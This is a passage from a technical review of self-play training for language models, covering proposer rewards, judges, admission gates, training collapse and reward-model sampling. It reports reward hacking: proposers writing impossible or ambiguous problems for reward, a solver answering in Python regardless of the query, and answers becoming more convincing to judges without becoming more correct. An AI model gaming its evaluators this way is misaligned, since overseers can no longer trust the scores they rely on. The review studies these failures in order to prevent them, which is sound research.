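Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid pseudo-labels by having the model write programming tasks. Each task consists of a program $P$, an input $i$ and the output $o$ that the program produces. The model writes the program and the input, and a Python interpreter runs them to obtain the output. The system then hides one of the three parts and asks the model to recover it:

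- in *deduction*, it predicts the output from the program and the input;
- in *abduction*, it finds an input that would make the program produce the output;
- in *induction*, it writes a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

The same model proposes tasks and solves them. If its solve rate on a task is $\bar{r}$, the proposer's reward is $1 - \bar{r}$. The proposer earns nothing for tasks the model always or never solves.

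Now a confident error like the one in the table earns the proposer more than a confident right answer, whereas in R-Zero both earn the same. A task that the solver gets wrong nine times in ten has a solve rate of 0.1 and earns the proposer 0.9, while a task that it gets right nine times in ten earns 0.1. When the solver is usually wrong, its one right answer gets the reward, so training works against the error.

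Absolute Zero raised the average scores of the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it had trained only on code.

Absolute Zero trains on correct labels, but in Huang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base it scored 46.42 in mathematics, a few points below R-Zero. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because only R-Zero trains directly on mathematics. But it suggests that relevant problems with many wrong labels can improve a model more, at least for three rounds, than less relevant problems with correct ones.

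The target difficulty seems to matter less than who supplies the answer. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) put R-Zero's reward for a 50% solve rate into Absolute Zero, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. It trains a model on practice problems that the model writes for one difficult programming task. The proposer's reward is the same as in R-Zero, but a reference program supplies the answers. On problems chosen for their difficulty, this practice raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points when the model could not check its solutions to the original task.

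A program's output is a correct answer only to the problem that the program solves. If the written problem differs slightly, a correct solution to it will fail the tests. Yoshiyama and colleagues therefore have the proposer write the program first and derive the wording from it. Running the program in an interpreter also doesn't show whether a task is worth learning from, or whether the model has already written many similar ones.

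### How the range of problems narrows

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares a problem only with others in the same batch, and only by its wording. The proposer can therefore avoid the penalty by reusing successful problems from the last round or by writing the same problem about different objects.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both. As R-Zero trained, its problems increasingly resembled those of earlier rounds, and problems within a round increasingly required the same reasoning. Its repetition penalty nevertheless fell steadily, which made the problems seem more varied. Li and colleagues call this the *diversity illusion*. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about cars and their wheels, but the same pair of equations solves both.

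The remedy changes which earlier problems a new one is compared with and how similarity is measured. A separate model translates each problem into a short Python program with generic variable names, and an encoder turns the program into a vector. The proposer loses reward if this vector is close to that of a problem from any earlier round. The solver also revisits old problems, which make up 30% of its training set. With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 50.68 in mathematics after three rounds and 52.59 after five, compared with R-Zero's 49.07. The labels still came from majority votes, so at least part of R-Zero's early decline seems to come from repetition rather than wrong answers.

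Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, uses a fixed map of mathematics instead. His method, Prism, sorts the roughly 12,500 training problems of the MATH dataset into 128 clusters by meaning and keeps a running count $n_k$ of how often the proposer visits each cluster $k$. With $\bar{n}$ as the average count, the proposer's reward for a problem in that cluster is

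$$g(p)\left(1 + 5\,e^{-n_k/\bar{n}}\right)$$

where $g$ is highest when three quarters of the solver's answers agree and zero when fewer than half or more than 90% do. An unvisited cluster multiplies the reward by 6, an average one by about 2.8, and one visited three times as often as the average by about 1.25. Prism outscored R-Zero by 3.98 points on AMC, a set of competition problems, and by 3.68 on a university-level set called Minerva.

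The map comes from human-written problems, so Prism is no longer free of outside data, as Mishra acknowledges. It also cannot reward a kind of problem that the clusters fail to separate. If unsolvable problems fall into the same clusters as solvable ones, the counts will look balanced even when the proposer writes no unsolvable problems. Wider coverage does not correct the labels either. For the four problems in the table, $g$ is 0.375 for the ambiguous one and 0.625 for both the nearly mastered one and the confident error. Prism therefore rewards ambiguity less than R-Zero does, but it rewards confident errors as much as near-mastery.

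Correct answers do not prevent narrowing either. Chae and colleagues tracked *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, during Absolute Zero training. It fell in both the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, although Python had checked every answer. Entropy stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role, and freezing the proposer slowed the overall decline. Chae and colleagues explain this by saying that updating one model for two roles doubles the pressure on it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on fixed problems also reduces entropy, so the decline is not unique to self-written problems. Entropy is an indirect measure of variety, because a model can phrase one kind of problem in many ways.

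Tests of Absolute Zero's models suggest a related limit on what the solver learns. The models beat their base models when each had only a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the base models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is what one would expect if training mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

Some of the narrowness exists before training begins. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models for 1,000 queries each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. DeepSeek-V4's queries contained the equivalent of 12.0 kinds and GPT-5.5's contained 11.1, compared with 20.0 in a sample of 175 seed tasks. The models also favoured different areas. If a proposer starts with one model's habits and its rewards depend on the same model's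 uncertainty, training gives it little incentive to move beyond the areas that model favours.

### When a judge scores the answers

A judge can grade essays and advice, which a majority vote or a code interpreter cannot. The proposer's reward can then come from the judge's scores.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, use one model from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in both roles. The proposer writes a query $x$, the solver writes $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$, and a reward model $R$ scores them. The average score is

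$$V(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(x, y_j)$$

The solver's reward is the score of each answer, and the proposer's reward is $-V(x)$. As Pre-PPO's filter showed, low scores can have several causes, and here the proposer can obtain them by writing a hard query, an impossible one or gibberish, or by finding a topic on which the reward model underrates good answers. The proposer's reward also depends on comparing scores across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training leaves arbitrary. A penalty for drifting from the original model makes gibberish less rewarding, but the proposer can still write impossible requests. After 1,000 updates, the proposer wrote a query requesting a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank.

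In some runs, the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most queries in Python, even when they had nothing to do with programming. To fix this, Kuba and colleagues had the original model rate each exchange on seven points, such as whether the query is clear and whether the answer is useful, and added this rating to both roles' usual reward. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

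They measured win rates against the original model on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge. A model that matched the original would win about a third of comparisons, since ties count separately. Self-play with the second score won 40.6%, and ordinary GRPO on existing prompts won 40.9%. When self-play started from the GRPO model, its win rate rose to 43.1%. Performance fell on Koala, the part of the test that resembles everyday chatbot queries, probably because the proposer's queries had become too orderly. The second score limits the damage, but it comes from another judge with its own biases. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone favoured the worse answer. Without a rubric, GPT-5.1 did little better than guessing, choosing the better answer 54% of the time.

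Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, retrain the judge as the other two models improve. The proposer earns 1 minus the average score of the solver's answers, less a repetition penalty. From a larger set of its problems, the system keeps those on which the scores vary most, much as eva favours large reward gaps. After the solver has trained on them, the judge learns from new pairs of answers. To avoid reinforcing the judge's own opinions, Chu and colleagues decide which answer is better from how the models produced it:

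- The solver's answer ranks above the proposer's answer to the same problem, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above the solver's direct answer.

Claude Opus 4.8 checked these assumptions. In the first round, it agreed that the solver's answer was better in 87.9% of cases, but that the assembled answer was better in only 21.1%. The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of case, so only about 55% of its first labels matched Claude's. Claude preferred the assembled answers in most comparisons from the fourth round onwards, and eventually in 70% to 80%, while its agreement that the solver's answers were better fell to about 66%.

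J-Zero nonetheless improved for all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same study. The table gives each method's average score for Qwen3-4B-Base at that method's best checkpoint.

| Method | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
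| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

*G-Zero* (2026) also targets open-ended tasks but uses no judge. Its proposer writes hints, and the solver learns to answer as well without them.

The frozen judge accounts for most of the gain on checkable tests. Progress with it levelled off after about three rounds but did not collapse. The scores on checkable tests are more convincing, because other language models graded the open-ended ones and may share the judge's preferences. On RM-Bench, an independent public test of reward models, the judge's accuracy rose after retraining from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style.

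Chu and colleagues' description of their method as starting from "zero data" applies only to the problems and the solver. The judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preference data. The gains were much smaller with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 1.9 points on checkable tests and 0.35 on open-ended ones.

### Scores that rise without accuracy

A judge's scores can also rise while the accuracy of the answers stays the same. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The model did not write these problems, so the judge's own effect is easier to see.

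Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training problem, then judged them without seeing the correct answer. It was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou made the model reply tersely, without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy had gone from 0.21 to 0.20. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with a comparison against the known answers, the pass rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 0.03. The inflation therefore came from the judge, not the training algorithm.

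The earlier formula for the observed pass rate shows how large the gap can become. Subtracting the true pass rate $c$ leaves

$$\tilde{p} - c = (1 - c)\,\rho^+ - c\,\rho^- \le 1 - c$$

At an accuracy of 0.20, the gap can be at most 0.80, and it reached 0.74. In a separate test with full reasoning, where the model started at an accuracy of 0.84, the gap was only 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the policy usually gets wrong, which are often the problems a proposer is rewarded most for writing.

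Other judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. The share that passed rose from 48% to 57% with a Llama judge and from 57% to 77% with a larger Qwen model. Even when three judges from different developers all had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers passed in the most favourable run. Training against all three at once made the answers even more persuasive, and the judges then accepted 73%.

Suppose such a judge also supplied the pass rates for a system that writes its own problems. If 94% of answers pass, R-Zero's formula gives the proposer a reward of only 0.12, and its filter usually drops the problem. The system would stop writing these problems even though the solver answers only one in five correctly. Nobody seems to have tested this combination directly.

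Zhou found a remedy that needs no answer key. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. In another variant, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and its verdict served as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds. This reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

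However, the judge in this experiment had an unusual advantage. It could solve 93% of the problems on its own, while the policy, confined to the terse format, solved about 20%. In a similar test on code, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters did slightly worse when it had to commit to its own solution first, because that solution was usually wrong. The method also requires an answer that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and advice, and it works only if the judge and the policy make different mistakes. In R-Zero, the reference is the solver's own majority answer, so on the problem where the solver is confidently wrong, an independent attempt by the same model would produce the same wrong answer nine times in ten.

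## Whether an outside check on problems keeps the loop stable

A system that writes its own problems can use outside information to check the solver's answers, as Absolute Zero does by running Python, or to check each problem before the solver trains on it. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two checks separately in *Survive or Collapse* and concluded that the check on problems is what keeps training stable, and that no reward they tested could replace it.

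### The gate and the rewards

In the experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base plays both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts what the program prints. Both roles train with GRPO.

The admission gate runs each program twice and accepts it only if both runs finish without an error and give the same output. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format enters the training pool. The solver trains on a mix of new and old problems from this pool, so a bad problem may come up more than once.

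The solver gets one of two rewards. A *grounded* reward is 1 if the answer matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. A *self-agreement* reward is the share of the group's 16 rollouts that give the same answer, right or wrong. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight attempts. That accuracy is measured against Python's output if the proposer is grounded, and against the proposer's own predicted output if it is ungrounded. An ungrounded proposer can therefore make a problem look hard by predicting the wrong output.

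Pu and colleagues tested seven of the eight combinations. They then repeated the tests in a small language with 15 operators and two integer variables, where every valid expression has exactly one value. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 in the small language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
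| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every Python run with the gate improved, and every run without it fell almost to zero. The pattern was the same on two related tests, predicting a program's input and writing code.

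When the solver had a grounded reward, removing the gate did much less harm in the small language than in Python. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to ungated Python proposers writing programs that depend on random ordering, the display of decimals or side effects. The output of a single run is then no longer a reliable answer, so even a grounded reward teaches the solver little. Expressions in the small language cannot behave this way, so the language itself prevents some of the problems the gate would otherwise have to catch. The self-agreement solvers got worse in both languages, so Python's ambiguity cannot be the only cause.

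The small-language test has 150 problems, so its standard error is about 0.04. The gains with the gate are modest relative to that error, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are far too large to be due to chance.

### Why agreement favours bad problems

Suppose a program prints a set of words in an order that changes from run to run. Twelve of the 16 rollouts predict one order and four predict another. Each rollout's reward is the fraction of rollouts that made the same prediction, so the two groups earn 0.75 and 0.25, which gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. Repeated updates make the majority prediction more common until all 16 rollouts agree and each earns the maximum reward of 1. No answer to this problem is reliably right, yet the solver now earns more on it than on a clear problem that it gets right half the time with varied wrong answers.

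Pu and colleagues found that under self-agreement, bad data earned high rewards and had a large influence on training, because agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems. A high average reward does not by itself give a problem more weight, since GRPO compares answers only within a group. The harm comes from the direction of the updates, which favour the most common answer whatever it is.

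Without the gate, the gap between the solver's self-agreement reward and its accuracy against Python's output reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that the solver agreed with itself almost completely and was almost always wrong. With the gate, the gap stayed small. The gate cannot correct a wrong consensus on a valid program, so self-agreement probably works there because the solver's correct answers match each other while its wrong answers vary.

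More surprisingly, the self-agreement solver collapsed faster when the proposer was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. Their explanation is that a proposer with access to Python's output writes cleaner programs, so the solver reaches a consensus on them sooner. The solver's reward does not ensure that this consensus is correct.

Some of the other results don't fit this explanation well. The gate also restricts training to clean programs, and with it the same pair of rewards reached 0.67. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38, and the run without it ended at 0.18. The paradox therefore rests mainly on a difference in speed between two Python runs. It does show that giving only the proposer access to the truth did not keep the solver from failing.

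### What happens when the gate leaks

To simulate the errors of real gates, Pu and colleagues let through a random share $\varepsilon$ of the failing programs. Neither role had a grounded reward in these runs.

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between self-agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind fell slightly, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but 0.004 at 40%.

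An average over several kinds of test hid this collapse. At a leak rate of 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 at the start of training. Comparing the model only with its starting point would therefore have shown no problem, although the strict gate had produced 0.619. The average did not fall below its starting value until the leak rate reached 70%.

The leak rate understates how much bad data the solver sees. If a share $f$ of all proposals fail, their share of the admitted problems is

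$$\frac{f\varepsilon}{1 - f + f\varepsilon}$$

If half of the proposed problems are bad, a check that admits all the good ones and 5% of the bad ones yields a set that is about 5% bad. If it admits 40% of the bad ones, the set is about 29% bad. When nine in ten proposals are bad, those shares rise to 31% and 78%. A check of constant quality therefore admits worse data as the proposer gets worse, and training on that data can make the proposer worse still.

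Pu and colleagues contrast their result with *Rate or Fate?*, which predicts that learning continues as long as Youden's index is positive. At a leak rate of 40%, the gate's index is still 0.6. But the two thresholds are only loosely comparable, because the prediction is about errors in judging answers to a fixed set of prompts, whereas the gate makes errors in choosing which problems to admit.

A strict gate can also admit too few new problems to sustain learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. The fully grounded run learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems arrived, more slowly until about step 440 as it reused old ones, and then stalled. Pu and colleagues, however, attribute the shortage to a lack of problems at a suitable difficulty rather than to the gate's strictness.

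Loosening the gate did not help. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when the gate stayed strict throughout. But the same leak barely reduced accuracy when it was present from the start, so some of this difference may be variation between runs. The paper suggests adding outside problems from time to time instead of loosening the gate.

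### Documents, human examples and target problems

Outside Python, a gate needs another source of evidence. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds one for agents that answer questions by searching. The proposer receives an answer, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that should lead to it. Since the proposer is rewarded more when the solver fails, it could write questions with the wrong answer attached. To prevent this, the solver first tries each question using the proposer's search results, without running any searches of its own. The question enters training only if the solver gives the expected answer.

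The documents come from outside, but the policy itself reads them. Lu and colleagues also mix in unrelated documents to make the check harder to pass. The check tests whether the evidence leads to the expected answer, but it does not rule out other correct answers, so some ambiguous questions can still pass.

Documents can also supply the answers. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the solver has to answer it without seeing the passage. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the method averaged 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them.

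*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds human-labelled examples to R-Zero instead. Its method, R-Few, shows the proposer between zero and five examples each time it writes a question, and also trains the solver on the examples. They make up 1% or 5% of a dataset of 232,000, which is about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. The table gives averages over nine mathematics and general reasoning tests. The scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE come from the SPICE experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

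| Method | Outside information | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

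R-Few also kept the questions more varied than R-Zero did. A measure of variety in R-Zero's wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered mostly because the questions had become much longer. With R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. Human examples from one subject mainly improved results in that subject, so they are unlikely to protect kinds of problems they do not include. The solver also learned directly from the human examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better questions.

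A third kind of anchor is a list of problems that the model cannot yet solve. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, started with 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. For each unsolved theorem, the proposer writes a simpler related one. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the Guide, scores how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem is. The proposer's reward is

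$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

where $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 1 minus the solve rate, or zero if the solver never succeeds or the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters could solve in four attempts each.

Without the Guide, the proposer learned to write long theorems that join many alternatives with "or". More than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The solver could prove many of them, but this did not help it as much with the targets. Bailey and colleagues extrapolate the training curves to estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is only slightly above the 1.1 points below which they advise caution.

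Removing the target theorems from the proposer's prompt as well eliminated the whole advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. The targets therefore seem to matter more than the Guide. Lean checked every proof in these runs, so correct verdicts were not enough to keep the problems useful.

### Why a closed loop runs out

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a general reason why outside material helps. If one model writes the problems, the answers and the verdicts, all three come from the same weights $W$. Let $F$ be some fact about the world and $D$ the data that the model generates from $W$ alone. A standard result in information theory then gives

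$$I(F; D) \le I(F; W)$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. However often the model rewrites what it knows, the data cannot reveal more about $F$ than the weights already did.

Closed loops can still improve a model, because a model with limited computation cannot use everything its weights imply. For example, a model can easily multiply two large primes and then pose the much harder problem of factoring the product. It knows the answer but could not have found it from the product alone. Training on such problems can turn hidden knowledge into a usable skill.

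To measure what a limited learner can gain, Liu, Qi and colleagues look for the model $P$, within a fixed size and computing budget, that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

for generated data $X$. The first term is the length of the model's description and stands for structure that the learner can reuse. The second is what still looks random to it. When they estimated the first term over several rounds of an Absolute Zero-style loop, it fluctuated sharply instead of rising. They caution that it cannot replace measures of accuracy, since some learnable structure is useless for the task.

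A simpler version can serve as an alarm. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, fit a small language model to the problems and answers from one round, then measure how much worse it predicts those from the next. If the small model fits perfectly, this *learnable information gain* is

$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}) + H(q_t) - H(q_{t-1})$$

Here $q_t$ is the data distribution in round $t$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far it has moved from the previous round's distribution, and $H$ is entropy.

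In a 15-round run of R-Zero, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked at 42.99% in round 4 and fell to 28.93% by round 15. Across six self-training methods, the alarm came one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues stop training when the gain stays low for two rounds. Adding selected outside data at that point raised their system's mathematics average by another 2.12 points.

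The alarm works without an answer key, which makes it easy to use but limits what it can detect. Because the formula includes the change in entropy, text that is more random can look like new information. A round full of new but wrong answers would also score well.

### Whether the gate matters more than the reward

Pu and colleagues' gated system was not a closed loop, even when neither role had a grounded reward, because its admission gate ran Python and so supplied outside information. Their experiments show that an outside check on problems can be enough for stability on these tasks, but they don't establish the broader claim that rewards matter less.

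The results in the small language also weaken the broader claim. A grounded reward is always valid there, and accuracy rose clearly only with the gate. When the gate was removed, accuracy held roughly steady with a grounded reward but got much worse without one. All the evidence comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and two tasks in which the solver predicts the result of a computation.

Other experiments suggest that the reward matters a great deal once the problems are good. *AgentEvolver* (2025) reports that an agent barely improved on high-quality synthetic tasks when a simple language-model judge supplied the reward. Better scoring criteria helped, and reference solutions brought the result close to that of training on human-written tasks. In SPICE, replacing the proposer's reward with Absolute Zero's while keeping the same documents lowered the average from 44.9 to 40.7, a larger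 drop than removing the documents caused.

Zhou's experiment is an extreme case because people wrote every problem and only the reward came from a judge. Over five rounds of training, the judge's pass rate stayed at about 0.9, and the policy's low accuracy did not clearly change. Accuracy did not collapse, which is consistent with Pu and colleagues' view of stability, but the model hardly learned anything.

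The learning algorithm can also be the limiting factor. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method that compares answers within a group, the solver's answers quickly became almost deterministic. For nearly every problem, it succeeded on either every attempt or none, so the proposer received almost no reward, and self-play brought no lasting benefit over ordinary training with the same algorithm.

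The evidence supports using a strict gate where one exists, but the loop still needs an informative reward.

### When the only gate is a judge

For essays, advice and most other open-ended tasks, no program can test whether a problem is sound. A judge can still be a useful filter, at least at first. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that does tasks on websites. The version trained only on the 2,322 attempts a judge had accepted succeeded on 41.5% of 381 test tasks, compared with 37.0% for the version trained on all 2,999 attempts. This judge filtered attempts rather than problems, and the agent learned by imitation, so the result does not show what would happen in a loop.

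Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated filtering in a simple setting. A model estimates a set of parameters, generates data from its estimate, discards what a verifier rejects, and fits itself to the rest. The verifier accepts data that are close enough to its own belief about the parameters. Let $e_k$ be the average squared distance between the model's estimate after $k$ rounds and that belief. Yi and colleagues prove that, for some constant $\rho$ below 1,

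$$e_k \le \rho^{2k} e_0 + \text{noise}$$

where the noise vanishes as the amount of data per round grows. The estimate converges to the verifier's belief, whether or not that belief is true.

Early results from such a process can be misleading. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's value for it is 11, and the first estimate is 9.5. If each round removes a fifth of the distance to 11, the estimate is 10.04 after two rounds. It then keeps moving towards 11 and ends up twice as far from the truth as it started. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate approaches 11, but the estimate still ends up there.

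Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a network that generates handwritten digits, which they retrained for 40 rounds on its own most realistic images. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the network improved greatly and then plateaued. With weaker verifiers, the gains ended early or reversed. The theorem covers linear regression rather than reinforcement learning, but a judge that accepts problems for training and also scores the answers could plausibly have the same effect.

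A proposer can learn to write the kind of bad problem that the check misses, which neither this theory nor the leak experiment accounts for. Pu and colleagues let failing programs through at random, so the proposer had no particular type to aim for. Suppose instead that a judge rejects every bad problem except one kind of ambiguous question, which makes up 5% of the bad proposals at first, so the leak rate starts at 5%. If those questions earn a high reward, the proposer will write more of them, and the leak rate among bad proposals can approach 100% without any change in the judge.

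Adding judges may not stop wrong answers from being accepted. Zhou proves that if several judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks, no rule for combining their verdicts can reliably reject answers they all find plausible, as long as the rule never counts additional acceptances against an answer. In his data, three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent.

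The remedy that worked for Zhou was to have the judge solve each problem first, but this helps only as far as the judge can solve the problems. If the judge solves each problem independently and accepts only exact matches, its false-positive rate is at most 1 minus its accuracy on those problems. That limit is 7% for the judge that solved 93% of Zhou's problems, but 50% for a judge that solves half of the problems at the edge of the solver's ability, which is little protection.

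Mistaken rejections are a separate problem, and the leak experiment did not include any because every valid program could pass. The judge that treats "no solution exists" as a refusal might reject all unsolvable problems as badly written. Training could still be stable, with a small gap between reward and accuracy on every remaining problem. The Python gate has a mild form of this flaw. It removes every program whose output varies, so the solver never practices saying that an output is unpredictable.

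A judge that filters training problems is probably safest when it answers a narrow question and something else determines correctness. Bailey and colleagues' Guide scored only relevance and clarity, while Lean checked the proofs. They also improved the Guide's instructions by reading the generated problems for flaws. If no checker like Lean exists, people need to read a random sample of both rejected and accepted problems, since neither the training reward nor the accuracy on accepted problems shows what the judge removed.

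## When the evaluator's own training data come from the loop

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and the loop can distort these comparisons too. Often the policy writes the answers and the reward model determines which comparisons people see. The reward model can then end up with a blind spot even if every person judges honestly.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

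A Bradley–Terry reward model turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that people prefer the first. For each comparison, call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other one $y_l$. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 and the gradient with respect to the difference between the two scores has a magnitude of 0.1. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and the magnitude is 0.99. A confident mistake therefore gets the strongest correction, but only if someone labels that comparison.

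Labels are expensive, so *active reward modelling* uses the current reward model to pick the comparisons that people will label. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use classical statistics to work out which comparisons are worth buying. They treat the network's last layer as a linear model, $R = \beta^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute. If $d_i$ is the difference in features between the two answers in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that people prefer the first, the *Fisher information* is

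$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

This matrix measures how precisely the labels determine $\beta$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.99, so a close comparison adds about 25 times as much information as a predictable one with the same features. Because of the factor $d_i d_i^\top$, a comparison also adds more information when its two items differ in ways that earlier pairs did not.

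*Entropy sampling* uses only the first factor and picks the comparisons closest to 50–50. *D-optimal design* uses both factors and picks the set of comparisons with the largest determinant of $\mathcal{I}$. D-optimal design produced the most accurate and stable reward models in a test of eight selection rules on two datasets.

Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so these rules use the reward model's own estimate. Suppose the reward model is 99% sure that people prefer an invented number to "no solution exists", when nine in ten people would prefer the second answer. A label would probably produce a very strong correction, but entropy sampling ranks the comparison near the bottom, so nobody labels it. D-optimal design might still select it if its features are unusual enough.

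### How uncertainty sampling gets stuck

More labels do not necessarily solve this problem, as Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) show with a simple example in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*. Their data lie on a line in four groups. The learner must choose a threshold and label everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
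|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Negative in the left half, positive in the right half |
| 4 | 45% | Positive |

The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2. It gets only the left half of group 3 wrong, an error of 2.5%.

The learner begins by requesting labels for a few randomly chosen points. If it starts with five, there is a 59% chance that they all come from the two large groups. In that case, the first threshold falls roughly halfway between those groups, inside group 3. The learner then queries the point nearest the threshold, where it is least certain. That point and every later one it queries are also in group 3. The threshold settles in the middle of group 3, with all of group 2 on the wrong side, and the error stays at 5% however many labels the learner requests. The labels it collects don't reveal the problem, because the final threshold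 fits them almost perfectly.

In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta blames measuring confidence with a single best classifier. After the first five labels, every threshold between groups 1 and 4 fits the data equally well. These thresholds disagree about group 2, so a learner that requests labels wherever plausible classifiers disagree would not overlook it. Dasgupta and Hsu's solution is to cluster the data first and label random points from each cluster. Their learner samples a cluster less often only after those labels show that nearly all of it belongs to one class.

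### Giving every item a chance

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, solve the problem with randomness. Their learner looks at items one at a time. It buys the label of item $t$ with probability $p_t$, which is higher for items that look informative, and gives each labelled item a weight of $1/p_t$. Let $S$ be the set of items whose labels the learner has bought. After seeing $T$ items, it estimates the loss of a classifier $h$ as

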